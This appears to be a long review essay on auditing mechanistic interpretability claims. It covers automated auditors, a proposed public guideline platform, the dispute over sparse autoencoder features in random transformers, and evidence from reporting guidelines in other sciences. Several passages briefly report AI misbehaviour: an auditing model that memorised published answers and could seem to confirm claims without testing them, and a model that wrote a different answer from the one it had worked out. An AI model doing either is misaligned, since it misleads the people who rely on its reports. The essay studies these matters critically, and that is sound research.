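Results on Tracr networks have been good, including those of the three search algorithms that Miller and colleagues tested. Both known circuits passed Shi and colleagues' tests, although they were guaranteed to pass the equivalence test because they perform identically to their networks by design. Since both circuits were correct, the results show that the tests accept true explanations but provide little evidence of how reliably they reject false ones.

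It is unclear how far this success carries over to trained networks. Every known circuit passed all three strict tests, and every circuit from a trained network failed at least one. The circuits researchers found in the trained networks may be flawed. Or training may not produce neat circuits of the kind a compiler does, in which case even the best possible description of GPT-2 small would fail. Tests on Tracr networks can't show which explanation is right, because Tracr only produces networks with neat circuits. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

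MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, instead compares methods on shared tasks. It scores how well they locate circuits and how well they locate the variables in a causal explanation. Researchers already knew two of its four tasks well, indirect object identification and arithmetic, but had hardly studied the other two, which are question-answering tasks. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary trained model, so the benchmark has to score a circuit there by its effects.

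### Automated auditing

Checking every claim by hand would take far too long, so Lan and colleagues want software to do some of the work. They built a simple example in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on points including sufficiency, necessity, causal interventions, null baselines and stability across random seeds. The language model marks a point as failed if the evidence is missing or unclear.

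They tried it on a toy explanation of the indirect-object task. The explanation passed eight of the ten points on the scorecard. It failed the two that require using several random seeds and checking what happens when the search has to choose between equally good connections.

This tool checks what a text says, not whether it is true. For example, one of the ten points only requires a claim to have found a small or minimal circuit. If a paper says "we compared the circuit with random baselines and it did much better", the tool can give it a tick without seeing the data, so a researcher could pass by inventing the whole experiment. A researcher who fails may have run the test and not mentioned it.

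The tool doesn't check whether the metric suits the claim, so it could pass the invented heart-attack study, which used a causal intervention and reported impressive results. Software like this could still be a useful reminder to authors before they submit a paper.

Lan and colleagues also suggest combining language models with probabilistic logic. The language model would extract results from a paper, such as how much performance drops when the researchers remove each connection in a circuit. Weighted rules would then convert these results into a letter grade and a degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that the circuit is minimal. The reasoning would be easier to inspect than a language model's opinion. But the rules can't correct a false number in the paper, and somebody has to justify the weights. Lan and colleagues say such scores should only be suggestions for people to verify.

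A more ambitious system would run its own experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model, the components of six published circuits and tools for studying them, and asked it to work out what each component does. A second language model, GPT-5, then compared Claude's answers with the published ones.

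The system did fairly well, but its score is questionable because Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published studies and could guess some other answers from superficial clues. An automated auditor that has memorised the published answer could appear to confirm a claim without testing it, and newer models will have been trained on more of the literature. Letting Claude design its own experiments also brought no consistent benefit over giving it a fixed set of results.

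Some disagreements were more useful. An earlier study had described one head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous word. The system's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The original label may still be right for the original prompts, but it is too simple as a general description. Using software to flag doubtful claims and having people test them seems a sensible division of labour for now.

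### What a passed audit leaves open

Lan and colleagues say that passing one audit doesn't make a study robust, because the audit may lack an important check. Without a null baseline, for example, a study could complete all ten steps and still describe components that matter no more than random ones.

Shi and colleagues worry that researchers may adjust an analysis until it passes. They warn that their tests could give developers misplaced confidence in a faulty explanation. An auditor who sees only the final version of a study can't tell how many earlier versions failed unless the researchers registered their plan in advance or kept a record.

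A passed audit also applies only to a specific claim, model and range of inputs. If the hospital in Lan and colleagues' story retrained its model or started using it on a different group of patients, it would have to repeat the audit.

A correct explanation doesn't show that the model performs well. Suppose the auditors confirmed that a few components make the triage model answer "urgent" when the input mentions chest pressure. The model could still miss heart attacks in patients with other symptoms, and the hospital would only discover that by testing its answers against real diagnoses.

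## How would researchers propose, dispute and revise a guideline?

Auditors need guidelines to check studies against. Lan and colleagues want researchers to write them in public, on a website where anyone could propose a guideline, post evidence against it or suggest a revision, much as people do with Wikipedia articles. They describe the site in detail but report no users or trial. They hope to test the idea later, possibly with surveys and workshops. Six of the seven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation, and four list no other.

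### From a small result to a guideline

The site would store experiments as well as arguments. Lan and colleagues mainly want it to hold results that are useful but too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, an extra ablation, an objection to a single graph, or an unfinished experiment that someone else could complete. One of their examples is Variengien's causal scrubbing test of the indirect-object circuit, which appeared only in a LessWrong comment. Other results are scattered across X and Discord, where newcomers are unlikely to find them and threads may disappear.

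Each guideline would start as its own page. Suppose a researcher proposes "Use Test X" because Test X was important for judging a circuit in Study A. Someone else reruns part of Study A, finds a serious flaw and posts the result on the page, along with a link to Study B, which supports the objection. The page keeps the proposal, the objections and the experiments together. When professional auditors choose which guidelines to use, they can read the arguments there and watch for changes.

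Lan and colleagues want guidelines to set only minimal requirements and to leave out personal preferences that nobody can justify. They also say people shouldn't adopt or trust an audit system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice.

### Tracing claims, verifying experts and counting votes

A claim often depends on other claims that readers never check. Lan and colleagues propose a tool called a claim dependency graph, in which users link a claim to the statements or plots that support it, and link those to their own support. For example, "this circuit explains how the model picks a name" might depend on the circuit's faithfulness score of 87%, which depends on the decision to replace everything outside the circuit with averages. A reader who doubts that decision could mark the link as weak. If someone later showed that an assumption was false, the software would lower the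 ratings of claims that relied on it and alert the people following those claims.

Researchers won't always agree on what a claim depends on, so each could copy a graph and change it. The site would also have separate public versions for everyone, for users who had proved they were human, and for verified experts. It would verify experts by reputation and references, roughly as conferences choose reviewers. Experts could take part in the expert version only within their own subfield, and could remain anonymous to the public.

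Users would vote on which claims and reasons to display. The site could give more weight to voters with a good reputation, or count a vote only if a language model judges its justification to be logical. Readers could also ignore the votes and see everything. To encourage contributions, the site would list each user's reviews, negative results and small corrections on a profile, which they could show to employers much as programmers show their work on GitHub.

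### A dispute over random networks

One draft guideline is that researchers should compare a model's features with those from random models. People have already argued about this advice in public, so it is a good test of how the process might work.

The idea goes back at least to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. Some maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomised the network's weights. A map that looks much the same with random weights can't be good evidence of what the network learned.

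Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders. (Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.) They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An embedding is the list of numbers that a model starts with for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. The team compared the trained models with four altered versions:

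| Version | What changes | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | All weights have the values they had before training | Whether training matters, although the weights also differ in size |
| Re-randomised | All weights are random, but match the trained ones in mean and variance | Whether training matters when the weights are of similar size |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but the model keeps its trained embeddings | Whether the trained embeddings could account for the result |
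| Noise | The weights stay trained, but a token gets new random numbers every time it appears | What score to expect when tokens have no stable representation |

The team trained autoencoders on the layers of each version and picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a description of what activated each feature. It then read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge which marks were correct. Scores for the random models were far closer to those for the trained models than to those for the noise version. The team found a similar pattern when they repeated some experiments with ten times as much training text.

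The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and an early version suggested that autoencoders give only limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. People soon compared the result to a 2009 study of a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many brain regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some would appear to respond by chance.

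Many of the replies accepted the new result but questioned how much it implied. Lan and colleagues cite an X post by Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher, that begins "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". A LessWrong thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, quotes from a test that Anthropic published in 2023. Many of the features Anthropic found in a random one-layer model responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and its researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. They concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

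A commenter in the thread argued that single-token features explained the similar scores. A random network can easily produce such features because each token still has its own fixed embedding, and a feature that responds only to "papers" is easy to describe accurately. Another commenter quoted and agreed with a post by Leo Gao, who had worked on large sparse autoencoders. Gao blamed the way researchers evaluate autoencoders and predicted that features from random networks would prove much worse on inspection. Lucy Farnik, an author of the paper, replied on X that "leo's take here is likely true".

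The printed examples from Pythia-6.9B support this explanation. Each of the nine features from its untrained and re-randomised versions responded to a single token in its top examples. One responded to "Stark", as in Starkville and Tony Stark, but Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Even a very simple feature could therefore get a bad description.

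Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spreads across tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "Mary" has an entropy of 0. One with half its activity on "Mary" and a quarter each on "John" and "Anna" has an entropy of 1.5. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models but generally stayed low in the random ones. In the largest trained model, some features had high entropy and still received good descriptions, which suggests they responded to an idea that many words can express.

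The version published at ICLR 2026 has the new title and makes a narrower claim, that a high average score isn't enough to prove that an autoencoder has found complex, learned computations. Heap and colleagues now also state that they don't claim autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. The revised claim is about the scores researchers use, which their experiment tested.

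### How the wording should change

Suppose that somebody had opened a guideline page with this proposal:

> Compare sparse autoencoder features with those from a randomly initialised model.

(This wording and the revisions to it are illustrations, but they respond to real results.)

The proposal doesn't specify which weights should be random. Heap and colleagues found that, on some measures, the re-randomised models were more like the trained ones than the untrained models were, perhaps because training changes the size of the weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with an untrained one could mistake the larger difference for evidence of a learned feature. A copy that keeps the trained embeddings still contains something the model learned, so it can help test whether the later layers added anything, but it can't show what a model without any learning would do.

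*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other possible comparisons, including a model with only one block of layers randomised and a model saved partway through training. No single version suits every claim, so the guideline should ask researchers to explain their choice:

> Compare the features with those from a copy of the model that has random weights of the same mean and variance. Say whether the copy keeps the trained embeddings, and why.

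This still doesn't specify what to compare. Suppose that, in a random model, 95 of 100 features respond to a single token and score 0.9, while the other five score 0.5. In the trained model, 60 respond to a single token and score 0.9, while 40 respond to a broader idea and score 0.85. Both averages are 0.88, although the trained model has many more of the features that researchers want to find. (These numbers are invented.)

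Small samples can also miss rare features. The autoencoders for Pythia-6.9B had more than 180,000 features each, and the team scored 100. That may be enough to estimate an average, but if one feature in 100 were of some interesting kind, the sample would contain none of them about 37% of the time.

The average score also barely changes with the quality of the autoencoder. Heap and colleagues trained some very small autoencoders on Pythia-1B. These reconstructed the model's activations clearly less well, but the descriptions of their features scored about the same. Measuring reconstruction instead wouldn't solve the problem. In tests on artificial data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

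Entropy helps, but not on its own, because a feature that responds to an arbitrary collection of words also has high entropy. The noise version of the models had consistently high entropy and poor descriptions. The guideline should therefore ask for both measures:

> Report description scores separately for features that respond to one token and features that respond to many.

Researchers also have to know what to conclude if the scores are similar. Lan and colleagues' rule that a circuit explanation fails if it still holds after randomisation would be too strict for features, because a description such as "this feature responds to the word 'papers'" may be true of a random network as well as a trained one. Similar scores count against using them as evidence of learning, but they don't show that the description is false.

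A higher score for the trained model suggests that training made a difference, but not that the model uses the feature. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing this kind of false positive "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well.

Researchers could also object that the guideline requires too much compute. A single random network doesn't show how much the scores vary between random networks. If a study uses B of them, the smallest p-value it can report is 1/(B + 1), so it needs 20 to get below 0.05 (1/21 is about 0.048). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many such comparisons take little compute, since researchers don't have to retrain the model. But a comparison like Heap and colleagues' requires a new autoencoder for each random network, and training 20 for a large model could take a lot of compute.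 The guideline could reasonably require one or two random networks, and more only when the scores are close.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also excludes exploratory work from its statistical framework, because such work produces hypotheses rather than testing them. Taking all of this into account, the guideline might become:

> Researchers who use a score as evidence that a model learned its features should report the same score for at least one copy of the model with random weights of the same mean and variance. They should say whether the copy keeps the trained embeddings, and why. They should also give separate results for features that respond to one token and features that respond to many. If the trained and random models score about the same, researchers should not use the score as evidence of learning. In exploratory studies, researchers may skip the comparison if they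 say so.

This is much longer than the original proposal, but two auditors are more likely to apply it in the same way.

A claim graph could have helped in this dispute. In their 2026 paper, Lan and colleagues still cite Heap and colleagues under the old title and take the result to suggest that automated labels "may not correspond to genuine concepts". Their wording is hedged but broader than the retitled paper's claim, and an alert from the graph might have prompted them to check the new version. A graph could also stop readers from counting the same evidence twice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* may look like independent support for the guideline, but it cites Heap and colleagues for its statement that autoencoders find interpretable features in random transformers.

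### Would existing sites be enough?

Researchers made most of this progress without a new platform. They already correct each other's work on LessWrong, sometimes in detail. For example, *stefanhex's shortform* compared sparse autoencoders with K-means, a simpler method that sorts activations into clusters and replaces each activation with the centre of its cluster. Two other users pointed out errors, mainly in the definition of explained variance. The corrected post reports that K-means explains 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better ones, and concludes that the result is not evidence for or against autoencoders. The comparison was a weekend experiment that might never have become a paper, so peer review would probably not have caught the errors.

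Lan and colleagues discuss several other sites and projects that overlap with their proposal:

| Site or project | What it offers | What the new platform would add |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Open discussion of papers, ideas and small experiments | Experiments linked to specific claims, and pages for guidelines |
| OpenReview | Reviews of papers, with verified profiles and anonymous reviewing | Reviews of small results as well, and at any time |
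| ARBOR, an open project by the Bau Lab | Questions about reasoning models, a way to find collaborators, and pages for partial results | A focus on checking studies and writing guidelines |
| Second Look Research | Open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies | A public debate over what the replications imply for guidelines |

None of these is designed to produce guidelines. Researchers could fill that gap by keeping a shared document on GitHub, where anyone can see each change, and linking every guideline to the relevant LessWrong discussions and replications. This would take much less work to try than a site with its own experts, voting system and recommendations, which may not be necessary. They could add claim graphs later if enough people used the document.

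### Who would take part, and who would decide?

The most immediate risk is that few people would contribute. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that checking other people's work takes time and currently earns little prestige. They suggest that a public record of reviews could serve as a kind of CV. This only works if employers value the record, and employers have little reason to value it until many respected researchers use the site.

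Opinions are also easier to attract than careful checks. In the LessWrong thread on the dead salmon comparison, two people gave their views but said they hadn't looked at the papers in detail or thought deeply about the case. The most useful comments came from people who had read the paper's appendix or remembered the 2023 experiment. A platform that counted contributions without judging their quality would reward both groups equally.

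Voting could hide good evidence. Suppose 40 people vote for "random networks prove that autoencoders are useless", and one person points out that the example features from random networks all respond to single tokens. That one comment is better evidence than the 40 votes. Lan and colleagues would let votes hide or remove unpopular reasons from public views to prevent clutter, though they say the exact voting system is still "to be determined". They want it to be hard to manipulate, but people can vote honestly and still be wrong. Having a language model check each voter's reasoning would only partly help, because a well-argued comment can rely on a false number. A better rule would keep any objection backed by evidence visible, whatever the vote, until somebody has answered it with evidence.

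Lan and colleagues prefer an open process partly because they distrust "potentially corruptible authorities", but their system for verifying experts would give established researchers considerable authority. In the expert version, researchers who build sparse autoencoders would largely decide the guidelines for sparse autoencoders, while a statistician with a good objection might not qualify to take part. The researchers who build them know the subject best, but a strict comparison with random networks could make their own results look weaker.

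A single company could gain too much influence by employing many of the most active users. If Martian ran the platform, it would face this problem from the start, whatever its intentions. Contributors could declare their employers and any financial interest in a method, and the site could limit how many editors come from one organisation or research group. Lan and colleagues list governance as an unresolved challenge.

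They also don't say who would declare a dispute settled. Users could revise a page at any time, and each auditing organisation would choose which guidelines to adopt. Two auditors could therefore read the same arguments and apply opposite rules. A study could also pass in March and fail in June because someone had edited the page in between.

Dated versions would solve part of this problem, since auditors could state which one they used. Somebody would still have to approve each version. One option is a small group of named editors, serving for a fixed term, who publish their reasons along with any serious objections they rejected. Researchers could reopen a question by presenting new evidence, but not by repeating an old complaint. Only journals, conferences, funders and regulators could make researchers follow the guideline. The editors could approve the well-supported parts and leave the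 rest open. For the comparison with random networks, the guideline could already require researchers to say which weights they randomised, while debate continued over how much better a trained model has to score than a random one.

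## Have research guidelines worked in other sciences, and who could enforce them here?

Lan and colleagues support their proposal with precedents from other fields, such as MIAME, a list of what biologists should report about a microarray experiment, and GRADE, a system medical researchers use to rate evidence. They cite these examples as grounds for thinking guidelines are effective, but don't give any measurements of what the guidelines achieved. Other researchers have measured some of the effects, which are mostly smaller than readers would expect from Lan and colleagues' argument.

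### MIAME and microarrays

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. The results mean little without details of the sample, the equipment and the calculations, which early papers often left out. *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues, 2001) proposed that every study describe six things: the experimental design, the array, the samples, the procedure for applying samples to arrays, the measurements, and the adjustments that make different arrays comparable.

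MIAME resembles the guidelines Lan and colleagues want. It came from researchers who called themselves a grass-roots movement. It set only minimum requirements and didn't prescribe how to analyse data. Brazma and colleagues wrote it to guide "cooperative data providers" and didn't try to close every loophole.

Journals enforced the MIAME guidelines. *Journal trio embraces MIAME* (Defrancesco) reported that *Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* had adopted them at the group's request. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that another journal would make the guidelines mandatory, except where researchers used a microarray only to pick out a few genes for closer study. MIAME's developers then called on journals to publish microarray studies only if the researchers deposited their data in a public database (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004,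 *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*). A later survey, *Public Availability of Published Research Data in High-Impact Journals*, found that 36 of 50 leading journals required such deposits.

The databases also helped. According to NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, researchers who provide everything on the submission form for GEO, one of the main databases, automatically comply with MIAME without having to study the guideline separately.

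The share of microarray articles with data in the two main databases rose from less than 5% in 2001 to 30–35% in 2007–2009. Piwowar (2011) measured this in *Who Shares?* by using software to find 11,603 articles from 2000 to 2009 and looking for their data. The software missed some datasets, and Piwowar estimated the true figure for recent studies at about 45%. In an earlier count cited in *Recall and bias of retrieving gene expression microarray datasets through PubMed identifiers*, a similar share of studies (186 of 397, or 47%) had made their data public.

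MIAME was not the only reason data sharing increased. In 2001, the databases were still under development, so researchers had few good places to put their data. Piwowar also found more sharing in journals with stronger policies, but authors who were willing to share may have preferred those journals. After years of pressure, researchers still didn't share the data from about half of the studies.

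In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (2009), Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues examined 18 articles published in 2005–2006 in *Nature Genetics*, the journal that had published MIAME. Two teams of analysts independently tried to reproduce one table or figure from each article. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, and couldn't reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data weren't available. Most discrepancies arose because the articles didn't fully describe the data or how they had been processed.

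This shows that a field can have a well-known reporting guideline, supported by leading journals, and still publish many analyses that nobody else can repeat. It doesn't show that MIAME failed, because there was no comparison with articles from before 2001, whose analyses might have been even harder to repeat.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage here. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, so researchers who study a circuit in it need only publish their code, prompts and settings for others to rerun the study. Outsiders can't rerun a study of a company's private model, because they can't inspect the model at all.

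### GRADE and medical evidence

GRADE instead rates all the evidence on a medical question, usually from several studies, as high, moderate, low or very low quality. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* lists five reasons to lower a rating: weaknesses in how researchers ran the studies, inconsistent results, evidence that applies only indirectly to the question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Three things can raise a rating, including a very large effect and an effect that grows with the dose.

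The GRADE Working Group, which *The need to reform our assessment of evidence from clinical trials* calls an "informal collaboration", developed the GRADE system. Journals and the organisations that write medical guidelines then adopted it. According to *Moving toward the Development and Effective Implementation of High-Quality Guidelines*, the *British Medical Journal* was the first to do so formally, in 2006, when it added GRADE to its instructions for authors of clinical guideline articles.

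If the ratings work, later studies should rarely change a highly rated result. Gartlehner, Dobrescu and colleagues tested this in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015). Professional reviewers in three countries rated 160 bodies of evidence using the version of GRADE that US evidence centres follow. Gartlehner and colleagues then checked whether each estimate stayed stable as new studies appeared.

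The ratings were poor predictors of which estimates would stay stable. Gartlehner and colleagues measured this with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that an estimate that stayed stable had a higher rating than one that changed. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. The ratings scored between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on how stability was defined, and the margins of error didn't rule out 0.5. The reviewers also agreed only moderately on which rating to give.

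A stable estimate isn't necessarily correct, since later studies may repeat the same mistake. GRADE may also be useful because it makes reviewers explain their judgements. But the result is a reason for caution about Lan and colleagues' idea of giving interpretability claims letter grades. Someone would have to check that claims graded A survive re-examination more often than claims graded C, and very few circuits have been re-examined often enough to make that possible.

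### A trial of a checklist

The best test of a reporting guideline is a randomised trial of ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for describing experiments on live animals. Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, worked with the journal *PLOS ONE*, which randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to two groups. Authors in one group got an email telling them to complete an ARRIVE checklist, listing the page where they had covered each item. The journal handled the other group as usual. Authors, editors and peer reviewers didn't know about the trial.

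The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts. Two trained assessors, who didn't know which group a paper came from, scored each one on about 100 questions covering the guidelines' 38 items, and a third settled disagreements. No paper complied fully. The median paper met 36.8% of the relevant items in the ordinary group and 39.5% in the checklist group. After correction for the number of tests, the only item that clearly improved was the description of how the animals were kept.

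| What the paper reported | Ordinary handling | Checklist requested |
|---|---|---|
| How the animals were kept | 52.1% | 74.1% |
| Whether researchers assigned animals to groups at random | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| How researchers chose the number of animals | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| Which animals they excluded | 12.6% | 14.5% |
| Whether the people measuring outcomes knew the groups | 18.8% | 19.2% |

The last four rows matter most for judging whether a result is biased. Random assignment shows the largest gain of the four, but Hair and colleagues didn't test it for significance. They designed the trial to detect large changes, such as a rise from 30% to 50%, so the checklist may have had smaller benefits that they couldn't confirm. The checklist also slowed editorial handling, with manuscripts in the checklist group spending a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six.

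A likely reason for the weak result is that nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. A paper could go forward even if its author entered a page number for an item it didn't cover, or ignored two requests for the checklist. Of the 332 accepted papers in the checklist group, 31 had no checklist.

Hair and colleagues cite more encouraging results from elsewhere. Ten *Nature* journals began requiring a different checklist when authors first revised their papers, and reporting improved significantly compared with other journals. Earlier research also found that reporting improves when somebody assesses compliance during peer review. Both results suggest that a guideline works better when editors or reviewers check compliance, though journals that check may differ in other ways.

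Another problem is that the assessors sometimes disagreed with each other. They agreed very well on whether a paper's title named the species, with a kappa of 0.90. On whether a paper stated its unit of analysis (for example, an animal or a cage), kappa was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. Hair and colleagues recommend shorter guidelines and testing whether different assessors apply each item the same way. Lin and Liu's coders also disagreed with each other.

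### CONSORT and other checklists

CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, has a longer record. In a 2012 review for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. The largest was that articles in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain how researchers kept the next patient's group secret until that patient had joined the trial.

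None of these evaluations randomised journals or papers, and few adjusted for differences between journals. Endorsement can also range from a sentence in the instructions for authors to a check by an editor. The review therefore supports the modest claim that reporting tends to be better in journals that endorse CONSORT.

Brain imaging may be the closest scientific parallel to interpretability, because its researchers also have to choose among many ways of processing internal activity. A committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping wrote guidelines called COBIDAS and asked the organization's members to comment on drafts. The guidelines, described in *Best practices in data analysis and sharing in neuroimaging using MRI* (Nichols, Das and colleagues, 2017), consist largely of detailed lists of what a study should report.

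*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) shows why such lists are useful but limited. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same brain scans, and no two teams used the same analysis. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis. A complete report would let readers see which choices each team made but not which team was right, and the same applies to Mahale's analysts.

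Machine learning already has its own checklist, which NeurIPS, a leading conference, introduced in 2019 along with a policy encouraging authors to share code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre et al., 2021) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to about three quarters in a year. The checklist's own effect is unknown because it was introduced together with the code policy and there was no control group. About a third of reviewers said they found the checklist answers useful.

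*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes a language-model assistant that Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues built to check authors' checklist answers for the 2024 conference. Over 70% of the authors who responded to a survey found it useful, but the team showed that authors could improve their scores by inventing justifications. Lan and colleagues' automated auditor has the same weakness.

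### Better reports and more correct findings

Almost all of this evidence concerns reporting, and a paper can report a bad experiment perfectly. In the ARRIVE trial, for example, a paper met the item on random assignment if it stated whether the researchers had used it, so authors could comply by admitting that they hadn't. That admission would still help readers, since Hair and colleagues cite evidence that studies with such omissions tend to overestimate effects, but it wouldn't make the finding more accurate.

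Fuller reporting wouldn't have settled the dispute over the algebra networks either, because a control experiment was missing. A guideline requiring such a control would change what researchers do as well as what they write, but the trials and reviews of reporting checklists provide little evidence about whether such rules work.

Registered reports come closer to testing this. Under this format, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Researchers then have less reason to keep changing the analysis until it gives a positive answer.

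Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Researchers may choose registered reports when they doubt a hypothesis, which could explain part of the gap. But psychologists are unlikely to be right 96% of the time, so much of the gap probably comes from selective analysis and publication.

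A drop in positive results doesn't prove that the remaining ones are true. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) looked at quality more directly by asking 353 researchers to assess 29 registered reports and 57 comparable papers. The registered reports scored better on average on all 19 criteria, including the rigour of the methods. The scores are still expert opinions, and the assessors could often tell which papers were registered reports.

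The registered report format would suit interpretability studies that test an existing claim, such as whether a published circuit still works on a new set of prompts. Mahale registered a plan in advance, as did He and colleagues, but neither had a guarantee of publication if the results were disappointing. Registration would do less for researchers exploring a model without knowing what they might find.

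### Conferences and funders

Conferences are the obvious first enforcers of interpretability guidelines because most researchers want to publish at them. NeurIPS already requires authors to complete its checklist, and the first question is whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions. That question covers much of what Joshi and colleagues want, but authors can easily answer "yes". A more specific question for interpretability papers would be "Which experiment supports the causal claim in your abstract, and what else could explain its result?"

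The ARRIVE trial suggests that adding the question won't achieve much unless reviewers read the answer and can act on it. Reviewers already have several papers to assess in a few weeks, so asking them to check two or three items properly would be more realistic than giving authors another 30 boxes to tick. An organiser could also test the change by randomly assigning half of the interpretability submissions to the new question, as Hair and colleagues did with the ARRIVE checklist, and comparing the published papers.

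Conferences can't enforce guidelines on all interpretability research, because a lot of it appears on LessWrong or on company websites, and the people who write it may never submit it for peer review.

Funders could enforce guidelines for some of that work. In the United States, the National Institutes of Health has required a data-sharing plan for large grants since 2003, and the National Science Foundation has required plans with all proposals since 2011. Piwowar found that researchers whose studies were supported by many NIH grants were more likely to share their data, though well-funded laboratories may share more for other reasons. Requiring a plan also doesn't guarantee that researchers will follow it. A funder of interpretability research could set aside part of a grant for another team to rerun the main experiment, which would also give researchers a reason to check each other's work.

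### AI developers

AI developers increasingly use interpretability as evidence about safety. They publish some of this evidence in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks at release. Conferences don't control these documents, and the company decides which experiments to include.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes cases during training where the model worked out one answer to a maths problem but kept writing another, apparently in distress. Anthropic reports that sparse autoencoder features related to panic and frustration were active in these cases.

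An auditor would first ask what is being claimed. The evidence fits the claim that those features were active, but the claim that the model was in a state like panic, and that this affected its answer, needs much more. The features might have been responding to the agitated text the model was writing. The auditor could check whether they are equally active when the model reads someone else's agitated text, whether similar features appear in autoencoders trained with other random seeds, and whether suppressing them changes the answer.

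Outsiders can't run these tests because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Unavailable data was the main cause of failure in the microarray study, and it will always be a problem for this kind of evidence unless companies give auditors access. A company could still commit to publishing the baselines and failed tests behind any interpretability result it uses to argue that a model is safe. It could also let an outside team choose some of the tests. The scientific precedents don't suggest that an unverified promise to follow a guideline would be enough.

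### Regulators and the EU AI Act

Lan and colleagues argue that regulators increasingly demand transparency, and their main example is Article 13 of the EU AI Act. It covers high-risk AI systems, including those that triage emergency patients, like the system in their invented audit. Such a system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions that cover topics such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight, and that include, where applicable, information that helps explain the system's output.

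Article 13 doesn't mention circuits, features or any other mechanistic evidence. A hospital might learn more about when to trust a triage system from the system's error rates for different groups of patients than from a list of attention heads. Lan and colleagues themselves note that the Act doesn't make clear how much transparency it requires.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices.

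Lan and colleagues also overstate the penalty when they say that violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. That maximum applies only to practices the Act prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring. A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, faces up to €15 million or 3%. For a large company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million, not €140 million.

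Their American examples have a similar gap. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender who refuses credit because of someone's spending must name the specific behaviour responsible, but lenders can often do that without tracing a model's internal computation. The Food and Drug Administration emphasises clear information for users of medical AI, but accepts that the devices it has authorised often have limited explainability.

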